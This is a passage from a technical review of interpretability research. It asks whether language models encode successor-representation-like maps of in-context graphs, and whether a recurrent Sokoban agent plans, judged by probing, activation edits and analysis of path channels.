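The gap between 0.62 and 0.49 is modest, and the larger gap between the error signals is hard to interpret. Demircan and colleagues recorded the activations at the comma before the next word. If they matched these activations with the surprise at that next word, the correlation should be low, because the model can't yet predict which neighbour will follow. The TD error for the SR also contains a 1 in the position of the current state. While the learned entries of M are still near zero, a feature that only detects the current word will correlate with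 this error.

When Demircan and colleagues removed the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Later features also correlated less with the SR, and the communities became less distinct. The feature evidently contributes to the task, but the researchers report no control lesion here, although they do for the other tasks. Some of the drop in accuracy may also be due to the SAE, because the intervention replaces the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, while the 24.3% is for the unmodified model. The experiment would be more convincing if the baseline were a reconstruction with every feature left in place.

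SAEs can also miss structure that unfolds over time. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that ordinary SAE features reflected only part of the geometry of a graph presented in context, while a method that separates predictable from new information showed the geometry clearly. A moderate correlation between SAE features and the SR could therefore understate what the model represents.

### A map as a by-product

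Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave language models random walks on grids and rings of unrelated words and found that the models' activations came to mirror the graph. They argued that this reorganisation allows the model to predict valid next words. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, an induction circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple", and this prediction is valid because consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours in the graph.

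The circuit has two kinds of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Previous-token heads copy information from each word into the one after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the context. For a 4×4 grid, Arditi switched off both kinds of head in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total probability the model gave to valid next words.

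| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words | Map in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without its main induction heads, the model kept the map but lost much of its accuracy, so the map alone is not enough for the task. Arditi then gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. One round of this produced a recognisable grid.

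Mixing is more closely related to M than Arditi's account makes explicit. If the random vectors form the rows of a table E, mixing turns E into (I + P)E. The successor matrix is M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, and I + P is its first two terms with γ = 1. Like M, mixing strengthens the slow eigenvectors of P relative to the fast ones. Previous-token heads can therefore create activations that resemble an SR just by mixing each word with the one before it.

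A longer memory would make the resemblance closer. Suppose a network keeps a fading record of the words it has read, weighting the current word by 1, the previous one by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. In Demircan and colleagues' graph, a random walk is equally likely to follow any path forwards or backwards, so after a long enough walk, the average record at a node is exactly that node's row of M. The record contains only the past, but a correlation with the SR cannot show this.

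M and the fading record would differ on a graph with one-way connections. If the words always repeat in the order A, B, C and γ is 0.5, the row of M for A is (1.14, 0.57, 0.29), because B comes next. The fading record at A is (1.14, 0.29, 0.57), because C came just before. Repeating the comparison on such a graph would test whether Llama's features represent upcoming words.

Arditi's explanation is also incomplete, because real attention heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it, and because previous-token heads are active from the start, whereas the map becomes clear only late in the sequence. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two different graphs and found that a model could encode both layouts at once in separate directions of its activity. Copying late-layer activations from one run into another transferred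 almost all of the preference for one graph. Shifting the activations towards that graph moved the predictions as intended, but shifts of the same size in control directions did not. The researchers conclude that the model infers the graph's structure in addition to using induction circuits.

A model that encodes a map from its context may still be unable to use it for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) had four open-weights models read a random walk on a grid of words and then apply a rule from a few examples, such as "name the word two cells down". The models encoded the grid, but their highest accuracies were only around 40%, on the 4×4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% on the same rules when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rules were not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call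 a representation inert if a probe can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. By that definition, an SR decoded during next-word prediction could be inert when the model has to choose where to go.

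## Future moves decoded from a recurrent Sokoban agent

The language models that Lepori and colleagues tested encoded a grid but often could not use it, so evidence that an agent plans has to connect what a probe decodes with what the agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, makes this connection in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The researchers use probes to predict the agent's future moves, rather than a successor representation, and then to change those moves.

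### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on a grid with walls. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, and every move has a fixed result.

In 2019, Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in *An investigation of model-free planning*. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three such layers, each with 32 numbers per square. When a layer updates a square, it reads the square, its eight neighbours and a summary of the whole board. The three layers update in turn, and the network makes three of these passes, called ticks, before each move.

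The DRC learns a policy and a value function from reward. It has no built-in model of the game and is not trained to predict the next board. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

Guez and colleagues argued from behaviour that such agents plan, partly because the agents solve more levels when they have to stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives them extra ticks of computation. In the network studied in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. But learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation, so the behaviour does not settle whether the agents plan.

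### What the probes predict

Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if it will not do so again in the episode. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never". They took both labels from the agent's later moves.

A row of M depends on how soon and how often the agent will visit each square, but these labels do not. Suppose the agent will step onto one square from the left in 10 moves and onto another from the left in 50. With γ = 0.97, the discount factor used in training, the two visits have weights of 0.74 and 0.22, but both squares get the label "left". If the agent crosses a square three times, a discounted count includes all three visits, while the label describes only the first.

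A state in Sokoban includes the positions of the boxes as well as the agent's, so for a level with 40 free squares and four identical boxes, a row of M would have about 3.3 million entries, one for each arrangement. The closest practical equivalent to the first label is a set of successor features that count the agent's visits to each square. These omit the direction of each visit and the movements of the boxes unless the experimenter adds features for them.

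A full row of M could still contain more than the labels, which give the routes but not the timing. The trained agent always takes its preferred action and the game is deterministic, so if no state repeats, the state t steps ahead has an entry of γᵗ, and the row gives the whole future in order. Bush and colleagues tested for timing separately by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares.

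### Probe scores

The main probes are linear classifiers that predict a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square in one layer. A second set of probes also reads the eight surrounding squares. The baseline probes read the same squares of the raw board.

Since most squares have the label "never", accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct and r is the share of squares with that label that it finds. Averaged over the five labels, a probe that always predicts "never" scores at most 0.2. These are the averages for the second layer:

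| Probe input | Agent's next step onto the square | Next box push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| One square, network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 squares, network | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3×3 squares, raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The network probes gain little from the surrounding squares, so the network stores most of the information about a square at that square.

The raw board is a weak baseline, however, because a probe on one square gets only that square's contents (a wall, a box, a target or the agent), whereas the activations there can include information from the whole board. Even an untrained DRC would mix information between squares. Bush and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting new probes after every million steps of early training. The probe scores rose during training, mostly near the start, so the architecture alone does not explain them. Bush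 and colleagues also found that the network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the time the scores became high.

### How the decoded routes form

To see how the routes develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 scores for both labels rose over these ticks in all three layers, so the decoded routes became better at predicting what the agent later did, even though the board had not changed.

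Specially built levels show the agent using the extra time to revise its plan. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. During these steps, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's planned first push changed when the path reached the entrance.

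An agent that looked up a stored row of M would not need more time for longer corridors. But the delay alone does not show that the agent plans, because a recurrent network that computes an SR from a one-step model also needs time for activity to spread.

Bush and colleagues propose that the agent runs a bidirectional search, extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Suppose a box in square 1 of a row has to reach a target in square 7, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. A search from both ends starts with the pushes in squares 1 and 6, adds 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, and finishes in two rounds. A search from the box alone would need five rounds. The agent also seems to extend the routes of several boxes at once.

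In some examples, the network appears to correct its routes. In some levels, the probes first decoded a short route that was impossible because the agent could not get behind the box, and later decoded a longer one that worked. In others, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. The network also formed routes in levels with no agent on the board, a kind of level it had never seen in training.

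The researchers also changed the walls during an episode, as in a test of transition revaluation. When they blocked a planned route, the decoded route changed to avoid the new wall in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the decoded route changed in three of five. The agent can see these changes, so this is a weaker test than one with unseen changes. The levels were hand-built and the examples selected, so they are better for illustrating the proposed search than for measuring how often it happens.

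### Editing the routes

The interventions are better evidence that the agent uses these routes. For each label k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ. To make the network represent a square as having that label, Bush and colleagues add the weights to the square's activations g:

g′ = g + wₖ.

They tested this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in 200 levels where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without the edits, the agent took the shorter option. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they used random weights scaled to a similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes:

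| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Success rates for the random edits varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the probe's advantage is least certain for the box routes in layer 1. The edits to the agent's path succeeded considerably less often when they did not mark the short path as "never", so they may work more by closing that path than by giving the agent a new one.

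Another experiment is harder to explain as simple steering. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap like the one above, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. In one version, they edited only the target square at the entrance, not the square with the box, so that the network represented the agent as going to step onto the target square on its way into the corridor. In layer 2, this often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing where the agent would walk therefore changed what it did with a box, as one would expect if the network checks its planned moves against each other.

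*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested similar probes on a separately trained DRC, using harder levels not designed for the purpose. A probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, an edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. A probe for the agent's own directions had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked as intended in only 7.1% of cases, and for at least one alternative direction in 20.7%.

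The low rates for the agent's directions seem to contradict the results of Bush and colleagues, whose edits to the agent's path nearly always worked. The results probably differ because their levels isolated a stretch where the agent walks freely, whereas in ordinary play it is often pushing a box, whose route then determines the agent's moves. A probe's F1 score gives little indication of whether the agent is walking freely or constrained by a box.

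### Path channels

The probes do not explain how the network builds a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of the DRC from the 2024 paper. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many could be read without a probe. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, activity is high at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

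The researchers classified 59 channels as path channels, which store the future movements of boxes, the agent or both. To test this, they erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not mainly due to the number of channels.

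The network uses its convolutional kernels, the small tables of weights that connect each square to its neighbours, to extend a route. If the push-right channel is active in one square, a forward kernel activates it in the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel extends the route in the opposite direction, from a target towards a box. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to continue straight.

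These kernels contain part of a transition model because they encode where a box ends up after each kind of push. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route. In the row of seven squares, a wall in square 4 would make the push-right channel negative there, then in squares 3, 2 and 1. The channel for a different direction can then become the strongest in the box's square.

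The agent chooses between routes through connections that let the channels for different directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Choosing between routes goes beyond what the recurrent network does when it computes an SR for a single policy.

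The mechanism agrees with Bush and colleagues on the main points: the network stores its routes square by square, builds them from both ends and uses them to act. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main kernels in four other training runs. But they argue that the earlier probes partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the path channels directly redirected the agent more often than editing along the probes' directions did:

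| Future movement edited | Probe | Path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The difference is small for boxes, so "predictive, not causal", the paper's description of the earlier probes, is too strong for that probe.

The activity along a route in the path channels does not appear to be discounted, unlike the entries of M. The network usually selects shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and can then suppress the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

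### Positions decoded from blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues reached a more limited conclusion about agents with a less specialised memory. They trained recurrent agents, whose memory had no grid layout, to reach a given point in a building while sensing only their own motion. The agents reached the goal in about 95% of episodes in new buildings, largely by following walls.

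The researchers trained networks to predict an agent's earlier and later positions from its memory. Earlier positions on the way to the goal were easier to recover than those on a detour the agent had abandoned. Another decoder could reconstruct a rough map of the space around the agent's path. A second agent that started with the first one's memory could take shortcuts, so the memory contained spatial information that an agent could use.

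Decoded future positions are harder to interpret, because a decoder could largely predict them from where the agent is, where the goal is and which wall the agent is following. The shortcuts are evidence that the agent has a usable map, but they do not show that it compared possible routes before moving. Bush and colleagues edited a decoded future path and checked whether the agent followed the new one, but Wijmans and colleagues did not run this test.

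### Why a regression on M would show less

A regression on successor features would probably succeed on the Sokoban agent. When Bush and colleagues simplified the first label to whether the agent would step onto a square again, the probes scored slightly higher than with directions. For squares that the agent visits at most once more, this label equals the undiscounted count of future visits. A probe for discounted visits with γ close to 1 should therefore also do well, and an experimenter might conclude that the agent had learned an SR.

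Each level has different walls, so the agent cannot have stored M for a level it has never seen. But it could have learned to convert a picture of the board directly into predictions, without planning. The evidence for planning, which a single regression does not provide, is that the routes improve while the board stays the same, that editing them changes the agent's behaviour, and that the weights show how the network extends, rejects and chooses between them.

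Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. The evidence is weakest for evaluation. The 2024 paper could not decode a separate value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value.

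The path channels partly answer this objection because they contain competing routes. But the network selects the route with the strongest activity, and that activity is not an estimate of reward. The network rejects routes that run into walls, which shows that it checks whether a plan is possible, and the corridor levels suggest that it also detects some conflicts between plans. Whether this counts as evaluating consequences depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

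The findings may also depend on the architecture. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and a push affects only nearby squares, so local kernels suit the game unusually well. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network with 24 residual blocks and no recurrence, which seemed to refine its routes from layer to layer, but its activations were also laid out like the board. Their results for a second game, a small version of *Pac-Man*, were only preliminary, and they describe planning by a generic agent in a generic environment as an open question.

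Finally, every target in Sokoban is worth the same, so the experiments can show that the agent finds a workable route and avoids some traps, but not that it would choose a longer route to reach a better outcome. Testing that would require targets with different rewards and an agent trained to take those differences into account.
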